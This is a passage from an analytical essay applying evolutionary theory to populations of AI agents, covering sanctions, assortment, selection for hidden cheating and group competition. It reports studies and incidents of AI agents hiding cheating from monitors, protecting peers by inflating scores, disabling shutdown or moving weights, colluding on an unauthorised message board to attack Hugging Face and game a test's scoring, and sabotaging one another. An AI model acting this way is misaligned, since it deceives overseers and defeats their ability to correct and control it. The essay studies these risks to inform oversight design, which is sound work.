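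The evidence is weaker outside this task. In a second task, teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gaps there were between 3 and 17 points, and testing, finding and fixing explained them consistently for only one model. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, and an independent ethics lead raised Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the level of a single agent. All the models were Anthropic's, and the agent in charge of safety was always as trustworthy as its teammates.

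That last condition might not hold in a population where defectors are spreading, and a defector with permission to change every file could do more harm than an ordinary one. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments in which AI agents held offices such as the treasury. With GPT-5 mini, 30% of runs contained a serious breach of the rules when authority was shared and oversight was collective, compared with 75% and 88% under two other arrangements. Structure doesn't always help, since one small Qwen model broke the rules in every run under all three arrangements.

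One agent should have the job of looking for harm, but others should be able to check how it uses its powers. This is consistent with both results, since shared responsibility did badly in the sepsis teams and shared authority did well here.

### Sanctions among AI agents

People who share a resource have faced these problems for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew eight principles from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) applies them to newer kinds of commons. Successful groups have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, and a say in the rules for those who must follow them. They monitor both the resource and its users, settle disputes cheaply, and have the right to organise themselves. Large systems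 have several layers of governance. Successful groups also use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.

Graduated sanctions make sense when monitors make mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of an honest agent's jobs and flags 6% of a cheater's. If one flag leads to a ban, 63% of honest agents will be banned within 100 jobs, along with nearly all cheaters. If the first two flags bring only warnings and the third a ban, the check removes 8% of honest agents and 94% of cheaters over the same 100 jobs.

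Several research groups have let language-model agents punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give it 1. People in the original version of the experiment mostly moved to the group with sanctions and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Agents running Llama 3.3 70B also moved there and contributed as much as people did, an average of 18.7 of 20 tokens, but they gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Agents running OpenAI's o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens.

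Llama's agents had hardly anyone to punish, because all seven agents in a group ran the same model and none of Llama's were free riders. Their behavior therefore doesn't show whether they would tolerate a cheater. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) tested agents that watched one party treat another unfairly. GPT models chose to pay to punish very unfair treatment more often than people did, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished at all.

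Letting agents punish each other can also lower contributions. Teo (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using groups of four agents running Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish lowered the models' final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas it raises people's by about 12. Three of the six models mainly punished the agents that had contributed most. Some people do this as revenge, but two of those three models did it from the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, so newer and larger models may do better. Teo also warns that the pattern was unstable.

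Agents that write their own rules seem unlikely to include punishment. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that six agents proposed and voted on with rules that an automated search had evolved beforehand. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. The evolved rules for a public goods game did include this and produced better results, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules and 0.34 for no rules.

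Punishment may not explain the evolved rules' success, because those rules also told every agent to contribute all its tokens. An overseer also removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so an agent that spent its tokens on punishing others risked elimination. This selects against policing, and agents that avoided policing may simply have understood the incentives. When Niranjani and colleagues made contributing wasteful, the evolved rules still forced agents to contribute and performed the worst of the three.

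That result supports Ostrom's view that rules should suit local conditions and that the people bound by them should help write them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studied five agents that shared a fishery and could vote on rules that the software then enforced. When fish were plentiful, self-governance raised the whole group's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't feed all five.

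Sanctions are also harder to use on AI agents because many of them remember nothing from one task to the next, and a warning can't deter an agent that doesn't remember it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, with sanctions that escalate from warnings to limits on how often an agent may act, then suspensions and finally bans. For agents without memory, these sanctions are meant to contain damage and alert the operator. An agent can also look up its own status before acting, as a substitute for memory.

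A sanction can select against cheaters even if no agent remembers or understands it. If agents suspended for cheating do less work and principals copy the busiest agents, cheaters are copied less often. This works only if the penalty affects whatever determines which agents are copied. Taking tokens from an agent in a game has no effect on selection if its principal never looks at the tokens, and banning an account has little effect if the operator can open another with the same prompt.

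### Selection for concealment

The main objection to policing is that it never catches every cheater, and the ones it misses are the best at hiding. A company that removes every AI agent it catches cheating may end up with agents whose cheating it can't detect, just as an antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria in an infection leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose that honest agents have a fitness of 1 and that cheating raises it by 20%, but a check removes half of the agents that cheat openly. Open cheaters then have a fitness of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and die out quickly. Other agents hide their cheating. The effort of hiding reduces their gain to 15%, but the check removes only a tenth of them, so their fitness is 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035. If the population starts with 90% honest agents, 9% open cheaters and 1% hidden cheaters, the hidden cheaters grow to a quarter of the population after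 a hundred rounds. However, the share of all agents caught by the check falls from 4.6% in the first round to 0.2% after ten rounds, at which point the company running the agents would probably conclude that it had solved the problem.

A few honeybee workers similarly evade policing by laying eggs whose chemical coating mimics that of the queen's eggs, so other workers leave the eggs alone. The trait is rare even though bees have policed each other for a very long time, which suggests that hidden cheating doesn't always spread. One likely reason is that colonies with many such workers do badly.

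Developers have seen concealment arise in training. Vaid cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. In other work Vaid cites, concealment arose even when training penalised only the model's final actions, and it carried over to new tasks. Both cases involved a single model in training. Nobody has yet shown the same effect in a population of deployed agents where principals keep some and drop others, although the logic is similar. Agents could even adapt faster than bacteria, which become resistant by chance, because an agent may work out how a check operates.

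One response is to vary the checks, so that hiding from one doesn't protect an agent from the next. In the example, if a second, independent check also caught a tenth of the hidden cheaters, the two together would catch 19%, and the cheaters' fitness would fall to 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93, so they would decline. The checks have to be different, though, because two reviewers that run the same model would probably miss the same cheats.

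Reducing the gain from cheating works even when nobody detects the cheaters. In the example, hidden cheating stops spreading if its gross gain falls from 20% to 15%, because 1.10 × 0.9 is 0.99. Shared credit in the DeepMind swarm would have had a similar effect, by reducing the gain from being first with a false proof. This approach requires knowing what cheaters gain, and it can also weaken the reward for honest work.

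Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure how much cheating remains. A model can't learn to defeat a check whose results never affect it. This separation is harder to maintain after deployment, because a company that finds a hidden cheater will want to remove it. If it drops the agents that fail the secret check and copies those that pass, the check becomes another selection pressure, and agents that happen to evade it will spread. The company can limit this by using the check to decide when to stop and look for the cause, such as a flaw in the grader, rather than to choose which agents to copy.

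## Cooperation among copies and relatives

Policing works only against cheats that somebody notices. Assortment, any process that makes cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, needs no detection because it leaves defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit. Assortment could be strong among AI agents, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model side by side. But the copies may still differ in their tendency to cooperate, and if they do cooperate, they may do so against the people they work for.

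### How like meets like

Descent is the simplest source of assortment. A bacterium that settles alone and divides is soon surrounded only by its own descendants. The members of such a clonal group have the same evolutionary interests, according to *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads*, so selection should favour whatever lets the whole group reproduce most.

Researchers often study cooperation among relatives using siderophores, molecules that some bacteria release to collect iron. Making them takes resources a cell could otherwise use to grow, and any nearby cell with a suitable receptor can take up the iron. The review *War and peace* describes laboratory experiments in which producers outcompeted non-producers when a single clone founded each group, but lost to them when several clones did.

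Limited dispersal, in which offspring stay near their parents, also keeps relatives together. Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015), in *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, grew siderophore producers and non-producers in compost. Rare non-producers could invade a population of producers but couldn't displace it. Non-producers did better when the researchers shook the soil with water, which probably carried them and the siderophores to new neighbours. An operator that starts ten agents from one prompt and has them work together creates limited dispersal without meaning to. A marketplace where any agent can hire any other mixes agents, more like shaking the soil.

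Relatedness within a species matters less for cooperation when other species share the public good, as O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018) showed with a model in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*. A file of known pitfalls that rival companies' agents can read would have the same problem. Bacteria may even cooperate more among unrelated strains, making more of a siderophore, a molecule that collects iron, because it starves strains that lack the receptor for it. *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* discusses both objections, but concludes that relatedness still explains cooperation among gut bacteria.

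Partner choice can bring cooperators together even if they are strangers, as when a soybean plant feeds the nodules that supply it with nitrogen. So can reputation. Suppose that nearly everyone in a population helps, but refuses partners known to be defectors. A helper receives *b* and pays *c*. A defector pays nothing, and receives *b* only if its partner doesn't know its record. If partners know the record with probability *q*, helping is better when

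*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *qb* > *c*

Cooperation based on reputation follows a version of Hamilton's rule that replaces relatedness with *q*, the probability that a donor knows its partner's record. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a gift was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the donor, so by this rule donors would have to know their partners' records more than half the time for selection to favor giving. An agent that can start again under a new name lowers *q*.

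### When relatives compete with one another

Relatives that live together also compete for the same food and space. If a cell helps its sister grow, but the extra growth only crowds out a third sister, the family gains nothing.

Griffin, West and Buckling, in *Cooperation and competition in pathogenic bacteria* (2004), varied relatedness and the scale of competition separately. They mixed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells that produced siderophores with cells that did not, and founded each group from either one clone (high relatedness) or more than one (low relatedness). For global competition, they pooled all the groups before choosing cells for the next round, so groups that had grown well contributed more. For local competition, they took the same number of cells from every group. Higher relatedness increased siderophore production and local competition reduced it. Relatedness also had less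 effect when competition was more local.

The teams of ten from the earlier examples show why. A cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 5, which its team shares. With global competition, an average cooperator is ahead of an average defector by 5*r* − 1, where *r* is relatedness. Its team is also more productive than the defector's, by an average of 4*r* per member. If a fraction *a* of competition takes place within the team, that fraction of the extra output only crowds the team's own members and has to be subtracted. To a good approximation, cooperators increase if

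5*r* − 1 − 4*ar* > 0, or *r* > 1/(5 − 4*a*)

The threshold is 1/5 if competition is entirely global, 1/3 if half of it is local, and 1 if all of it is local. In the last case, even a team of pure cooperators gets no more places in the next round than a team of pure defectors. By the same formula, raising relatedness (*r*) from 0 to 1 adds 5 units to a cooperator's advantage when competition is entirely global, but only 1 when it is entirely local.

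In the example of two teams with 8 and 2 cooperators, relatedness was 0.36 and the cooperators' overall share rose from 50% to 51.7%. If both teams had contributed the same number of copies to the next round, the cooperators' share would have fallen to 48.7%.

A company can accidentally create local competition by giving every team ten places, regardless of the team's results, and filling them with copies of that team's highest scorers. Copies of one model also competed with one another for credit in the DeepMind swarm.

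### Relatedness for one trait at a time

Two agents that run the same model can be more closely related for some traits than for others, because people copy the parts of an agent separately. Suppose that a large market consists of teams of ten agents. In each team, all ten agents run one model, and two operators have each written the system prompt for five of them. The agents share memory stores in pairs, and each agent has instructions written by a different user. Apart from this, teams form at random, and competition is global.

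If some agents contribute to a shared file and others don't, and this difference comes from only one of these channels, then relatedness is the chance that two agents drawn at random from a team got the trait from the same source. The same agent can be drawn twice. With two operators who each account for half the team, for example, relatedness is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

| Where the trait is held | Sources in a team of ten | Relatedness | Cooperators' average advantage |
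|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| System prompt | Two operators | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Memory | Five stores | 0.2 | 0 |
| User's instructions | Ten users | 0.1 | −0.5 |

In the same teams, selection would therefore favour contributing if agents' behaviour comes from the model's weights, and free-riding if it comes from users' instructions. Running one model everywhere does not protect a company against a user who tells an agent to take more than its share.

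Animals have a milder version of this. Half-siblings with the same mother have a relatedness of only 1/4 for most genes, but they share all their mitochondrial DNA because it comes from the mother alone.

Agents with the same weights can fight when their instructions conflict. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents into one codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down one another, often using extreme measures, including sabotage.

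Relatedness also depends on the rest of the population. If every agent in a market runs the same model, an agent's partner is no more likely to be its copy than any other agent in the market, and the weights contain no variation for selection to act on. Any cooperation that comes from the weights is then a result of how the developer trained the model. The weights and the prompt aren't fully independent channels, since one model may follow a selfish prompt that another softens or ignores. In Willis and colleagues' common pool game, for example, Gemini's "Selfish" strategies were mild.

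### Tags that can be faked

Cooperators could also find one another by a visible sign, or tag. Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Such a gene could spread among strangers, but only as long as those with green beards are also helpful.

Suppose agents meet in pairs, and a helper gives up 1 unit so that any tagged partner gains 3. Two helpers each gain 2. A faker, which has the tag but never helps, gains 3 from a helper, and the helper loses 1. If a fraction *f* of tagged agents are fakers, a helper averages 3(1 − *f*) − 1 when it meets a tagged agent, and a faker averages 3(1 − *f*). Fakers always average 1 unit more, so they spread. Once they make up more than two-thirds of tagged agents, helpers would do better with no tag at all.

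Bacteria in soil and ponds seem to be in a contest between producers of siderophores, which are molecules that collect iron, and cheaters that use siderophores without making them. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, found that producers release different types of siderophore, each of which needs a matching receptor. This protects producers from non-producers that lack the right receptor, but non-producers carry genes for several receptors, so they can exploit several types of producer. A new type of siderophore probably protects its makers only until a cheater acquires the matching receptor.

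A phrase in a prompt would be a very poor tag for identifying cooperators, because anyone can paste it into another prompt. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge, but it proves only who runs an agent or which model it uses. If an agent's behavior depends on its latest instructions, a genuine signature could still come from a defector.

### Agents that read each other's code

A program that others can read predicts an agent's behavior better than the agent's name does, provided the agent actually runs that program. In what game theorists call an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads its opponent's program before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because the other program would then defect.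 But it also defects against a copy that differs only by an extra space or a renamed variable.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write programs that cooperate without being exact copies. They asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to separately write programs that would cooperate with similar programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. However, the instructions also suggested that programs start by cooperating and fall back on tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, so they might have cooperated nearly as often without reading any code.

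Language models can predict fairly well how such programs will behave. Given 239 strategies written by people, the best model correctly predicted whether a program would keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds in 88% of cases. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

In the main experiment, agents running Kimi K2 had one of three goals. Payoff maximisers tried to score as much as possible. Cooperative agents tried to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead opponents whenever that would raise their score. Over ten rounds, each agent rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs for every pairing and used the replicator equation to calculate which goals would spread if agents met at random.

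The result depended on the game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from that player. Payoff maximisers took over there from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mix determines which type wins.

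The stable population of deceivers may be less alarming than it sounds. The labels describe what the agents were allowed to do, not necessarily what they did, and in the prisoner's dilemma their programs became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Deceptive agents generally didn't earn much more than their opponents. It is also unclear how much the open code contributed, because programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and far less afterwards. A control group that couldn't see any code would show how much it mattered. The calculation also used fixed payoffs, so agents couldn't adapt their programs as one type became more common.

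In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent tried to disguise its code. It planned to predict its opponent's next move while appearing to follow a simple rule. It intended to reuse the opponent's own functions so that its program would look "harmless and familiar", and to add a decoy function that never ran. The program it submitted used the opponent's functions but not the decoy. A reader who judged programs by similarity could have mistaken it for a relative.

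Outside such games, the most important part of an agent, its model's weights, may be impossible to interpret. Nobody can yet predict from billions of weights what a model will do in every situation, and an operator can change a prompt after another agent has inspected it. Open code would be more useful if each agent submitted a small program to act for it and a neutral computer ran that program unchanged.

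### Models that protect other models

Cooperation among agents does not always serve their principals' purposes. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested models in situations where protecting another AI agent would conflict with their assigned task. A model had to assess the other agent or manage the server that stored the other agent's weights. If the model did the job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down. Nobody asked the model to protect it, but files or notes described how the two had worked together before.

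All eight models, from six developers, sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or moved its weights elsewhere, and some behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task. Protection rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other agent had been cooperative, which is how reputation should work among cooperators. But models also protected agents with a poor record.

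A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of these results in five of the models. The size of the effect is less certain, since the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also tested whether models would protect a human employee facing dismissal. Across four models, they protected people and AI agents to a similar extent, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty to AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers don't know the cause. They suggest several possible causes, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real preference for preservation.

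Selection could spread such leniency, although none of these explanations involves selection and the experiments didn't copy any agents. A reviewer loses almost nothing by inflating a score, so *c* in Hamilton's rule is close to zero and even low relatedness is enough. Suppose two models compete for work inside a company and each reviews its own copies. If one is lenient and the other strict, the lenient model's copies will get better scores for the same work. If the company copies the agents with the best scores, it will spread the lenient model and its leniency. Having each model review the other's work would remove that advantage, although two lenient models would still pass each other's bad work.

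### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents cooperated against their developer on a much larger scale. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored so that the agents could cheat on it. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete honestly.

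Most of these agents were copies of the same model. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that an internal OpenAI model was the main participant and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Some agents with the same task formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". METR found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

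Shared weights probably don't explain why these agents came together, since many agents running the same models never found the board. The agents that found it had mostly been looking for a way to cheat. Anderson points out that such agents may have been easier to draw into an attack, which could also explain why nobody has found an agent that tried to report or stop it. The board in effect grouped cheaters together. Such assortment helps any trait whose carriers benefit from meeting one another, including a willingness to cheat the principal.

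Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which resembles the altruism of worker bees. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the group recruited agents that were near the end of their runs or had seen forbidden answers, which they believed would disqualify them. Agents that expected to fail anyway may have given up very little by helping.

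In the DeepMind swarm, 24 of 100 agents protested against the cheating, whereas Axios reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents on the message board considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The scale of competition may partly explain the difference. DeepMind's agents were rivals, while OpenAI's had many different tasks and would all have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. But the agents also ran on different models, and OpenAI had switched off some monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Training may also have mattered. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents.

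Nobody copied agents according to their success during the attack, so the incident isn't an example of selection between deployed agents. But Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If those boards helped agents earn reward, training could have strengthened the habit. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

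### Failing together

Identical agents can also do harm without cooperating, because they make the same mistakes. In the middle of the twentieth century, a soil fungus ruined plantations of the Gros Michel banana in many countries. The plants were clones, so they were all vulnerable to it.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance per day of reading a text that makes it misbehave. If the failures are independent, about ten agents misbehave each day, and almost never more than 25. If all the agents run the same model and read the same texts, all 1,000 misbehave together on an average of one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases, but a company that can clean up after 25 agents may not be able to clean up after 1,000.

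Suppose that the company uses four models, with 250 agents each, and that the models fail independently. At least one model will fail on about four days in 100, so failures will be more frequent, but all four will fail together only once in 100 million days. Real models don't fail independently, since developers train them on much of the same text, so all four would fail together far more often than that. Mixing models still helps as long as they fail on somewhat different inputs.

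Anderson argues that safety researchers underestimate this kind of risk. Researchers often look for models that pursue a hidden goal everywhere, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack misbehaved in a particular situation. If something in a situation causes one copy to misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to misbehave too. The cause might be a message that agents pass to one another, or something in an environment they share, such as a large codebase. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would therefore not rule out a sudden failure of many copies at once.

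### Uniform and mixed populations

A company choosing between one model and several has to weigh these risks against the protection that relatedness gives. Copies of one model have less to gain by competing with one another, at least for traits encoded in the weights, so a team of them needs less policing. Relatedness is also one reason the cells of an animal's body mostly cooperate.

Uniformity also removes the variation that selection needs, leaving a company without alternatives when conditions change. By this argument, a population should tolerate differences and even small conflicts among its members as long as they do little harm, because some may prove useful later. In evolution, slightly harmful variants can persist whether or not they are useful, because chance outweighs selection when a variant's disadvantage is smaller than about 1/*N* in a population of *N*, so selection can't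 reliably remove it.

The same limit can let cheating spread in a company without anyone noticing the harm it does. Suppose a company has 20 teams of ten agents, and a minor form of cheating raises an agent's fitness by 1% but lowers its team's by 1%. Ranking all 200 agents together reveals differences as small as about 0.5%, so the cheating spreads. Ranking the 20 teams reveals only differences of about 5% or more, so the company misses the harm. Tolerating small conflicts is therefore safe only if someone checks that they stay small. A species can also preserve variety even if it loses many individuals to bad variants, but a hospital can't try out harmful agents on its patients for that purpose.

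A company could try to get some of the benefits of both variety and similarity, because it can choose its agents' rules about sharing separately from the models they run on. It might use several models, so that its agents solve problems in different ways and fail on different inputs, but give them all the same rules. This would work only as far as the models follow the rules in the same way, which the company would have to test.

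The case for variety is strongest for monitors, the AI systems that watch other agents. Anderson recommends choosing them from a different model family. That reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but the monitor may still be lenient, since models from six developers protected other agents in Potter and colleagues' study.

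## Competition between teams and companies

Animal breeders had to choose between selecting individuals and selecting groups long before anyone ran teams of AI agents. A breeder who keeps the hens that lay the most eggs may also be keeping bullies, since a hen in a shared cage can do well by pecking its cagemates. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment on White Leghorns that began in 1982 and selected whole cages instead. The hens in each cage were daughters of one father, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a unit. The results changed greatly within four generations:

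| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in days | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen placed in a cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If the later hens had lived for 348 days but laid at the old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each. The later hens' death rate was also close to the 9.1% rate among unselected hens that lived alone, so selection had removed nearly all the extra deaths caused by sharing a cage. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

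Muir didn't compare these hens with a line bred by selecting individual birds, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse that method would have done. The hens in each cage were at least half-sisters, so high relatedness and selection between cages worked together. The same would happen if a company built each team of agents from one lineage and judged the team by its total output.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment on bacteria with a better control. It used 60 small communities, each a mixture of a red and a green strain that differed only in their fluorescent protein. The green strain grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to found two new ones. The mixtures survived for 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the 30 communities at random,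 the green strain took over every time.

These communities couldn't reproduce by themselves, but the researchers kept them apart, discarded some and copied others, which was enough for selection to act on whole communities. Rainey calls such outside support ecological scaffolding. A company can do the same with its agents, because it decides which agents work together and which teams to copy.

### Groups that grow and split

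Groups can also favour cooperators without a breeder. In 2006 the theorists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled a population of *m* groups with up to *n* members each. A cooperator pays *c* to give another member of its group *b*. Members with higher payoffs have more offspring, which stay in the group. When a group outgrows its limit, usually one member dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and another group, chosen at random, disappears. If selection is weak, splits are rare and both *n* and *m* are large, selection favours cooperators when

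*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Because splits are rare, either cooperators or defectors will normally have taken over a group before it divides. For a single cooperator's descendants to take over the whole population, they must first take over their own group, and then that group's offshoots must replace all the other groups. Selection opposes the first step with a strength proportional to *n* × *c*, because chance matters less in a larger group and a small disadvantage therefore has more effect. It favours the second step with a strength proportional to *m* × (*b* − *c*), because a group of cooperators earns *b* − *c* more per member than a group of defectors. Selection favours cooperators overall if *m*(*b* − *c*) > *nc*, which rearranges to the condition above.

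Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents, and an agent can use 1 unit of its computing budget to save a teammate 3, so *b*/*c* is 3. With 100 teams of 20, *b*/*c* has to exceed 1.2, so selection favours helping. With 20 teams of 100, it has to exceed 6, so selection opposes helping. The threshold is 3 at about 32 teams of 63. "Favours" means only that a lone helper's chance of taking over is better than 1 in 2,000, the chance it would have if helping made no difference. The helper will still usually die out.

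If members can move between groups, the threshold rises by the average number of migrants a group sends out during its lifetime. With 100 teams of 20 and two migrants per team, it rises from 1.2 to 3.2, and selection no longer favours helping. Copying cheats from other teams would probably have a similar effect, even if no agent moved.

The model also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that this whole family of models shares that assumption. A company breaks it by giving each department a fixed number of teams. Related teams then compete with one another, which weakens selection for cooperation just as competition among related individuals does.

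Many companies would select strongly, by copying their best agents and dropping the worst, and this can change the result. In the collective risk game, Huynh and colleagues found that Gemini replaced the low-contributing Qwen as the winner once the population had seven or eight agents. But neither model's win held under weak selection, or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

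### Teams that succeed at others' expense

Rivalry between groups may raise cooperation within them even when agents don't copy the winners. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents played a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and were most likely to cooperate at a first encounter when their groups competed. The size of the effect depended on how well the model understood the situation.

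A team that works well together can do more harm to everyone else. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Ten were consulting projects based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was illegal, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. On average, teams scored higher on business goals but lower on ethics, measured by how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

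With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused the work more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals. For a proposal to increase the use of a social media service, single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41. People who rated a sample of proposals without knowing their source found the same gap.

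Shen and colleagues also saw that when some agents objected and refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves. Judged only by the team's business score, the agents that refused were defectors because they left the work to their teammates, but they were the ones behaving well in terms of harm to the public.

Shen and colleagues plotted the best results for two tasks, a bank's loans and the treatment of sepsis. In both, the most effective solutions came from teams and were also the least ethical. A company that copied the teams with the best business results would probably copy the teams that produced these solutions. The experiment didn't copy successful teams, so it doesn't show selection.

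In the sepsis task that Srinivasan and colleagues used, the business score is 0 if the average cost per patient is $4,000 and 1 if it is $500. A program that treats exactly the 28 patients with sepsis, out of 100, costs $1,480 on average and scores 0.72. A program that treats nobody costs $500 and scores 1, although every untreated case of sepsis in this task is fatal. A hospital chain that copied teams by cost alone would end up with the second program.

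It would also be hard to predict which model's teams will cause such harm. Of the five models in that study, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on another task. Muir's breeding programme avoided the problem because the hens he wanted to live longer also produced the eggs. In the sepsis task, however, the patients are outsiders whose deaths don't lower the team's score.

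### One act at three levels

In the earlier example of five coding agents, an agent loses 2 units by writing an entry in the shared file, and each of the five gains 1 unit. Now suppose that the entries describe ways to charge customers for services they didn't order, and that customers lose 8 units for each entry.

| Who is counted | Net effect of one more entry |
|---|---|
| The agent that writes it | −1 |
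| All five of the company's agents | +3 |
| The company and its customers | −5 |

An agent that stops writing succeeds by defecting against its company, but its free-riding benefits the public. This is because the company defects against the public by overcharging, and it does so successfully when all its agents write. If the company ends free-riding, whether by policing its agents, copying whole teams or running only copies of one agent, it gets better at overcharging.

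Success at one level doesn't always mean defection at the next. Entries about real pitfalls in the code would probably help customers too, and a company that won business with them would harm only its rivals. How much the public benefits from suppressing defectors within a team therefore depends on the work the team does.

Selection among companies can suppress defectors within a company, but there is hardly any selection among societies to suppress harmful companies. Societies are few and change slowly, and no one copies the successful ones every few weeks. Laws have to deter harmful companies instead. If the company had to repay the 8 units whenever an authority caught it, overcharging would stop being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeded 3/8. With a penalty of three times the harm, a chance above 1/8 would be enough. The same conflict can arise one level higher, where a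 government may tolerate companies that overcharge only foreigners.

### What *From Firms to Computation* demonstrates

Harré makes the most developed attempt to apply multilevel selection to companies that employ both people and AI agents. He treats a company as a set of linked games among its members and examines which rules for those games will spread. His worked example is a prisoner's dilemma with rising penalties. Both players serve one year if they cooperate and two if they defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore shortens a player's sentence by a year whatever the other player does.

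Harré adds λ*k* years to the sentence of a defector with *k* recorded defections, so defecting stops being worthwhile once λ*k* is greater than 1. If λ is 0.4, that happens at the third recorded defection. This shows that growing penalties can make cooperation the better choice, but it assumes that somebody records every defection against the right agent and that an operator can't reset *k* to zero by starting a fresh copy.

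Harré proposes using the replicator equation to describe how sets of rules spread among companies. The fitness of a set of rules is how well the people and AI agents under it perform and complement each other, minus the cost of running the rules. Harré argues that competition will then naturally select for AI systems that serve human aims. But this fitness has no term for customers or the public, so a rule that made every agent contribute to the overcharging file would count as a success and spread. Harré also supports government oversight, which would have to account for customers and the public.

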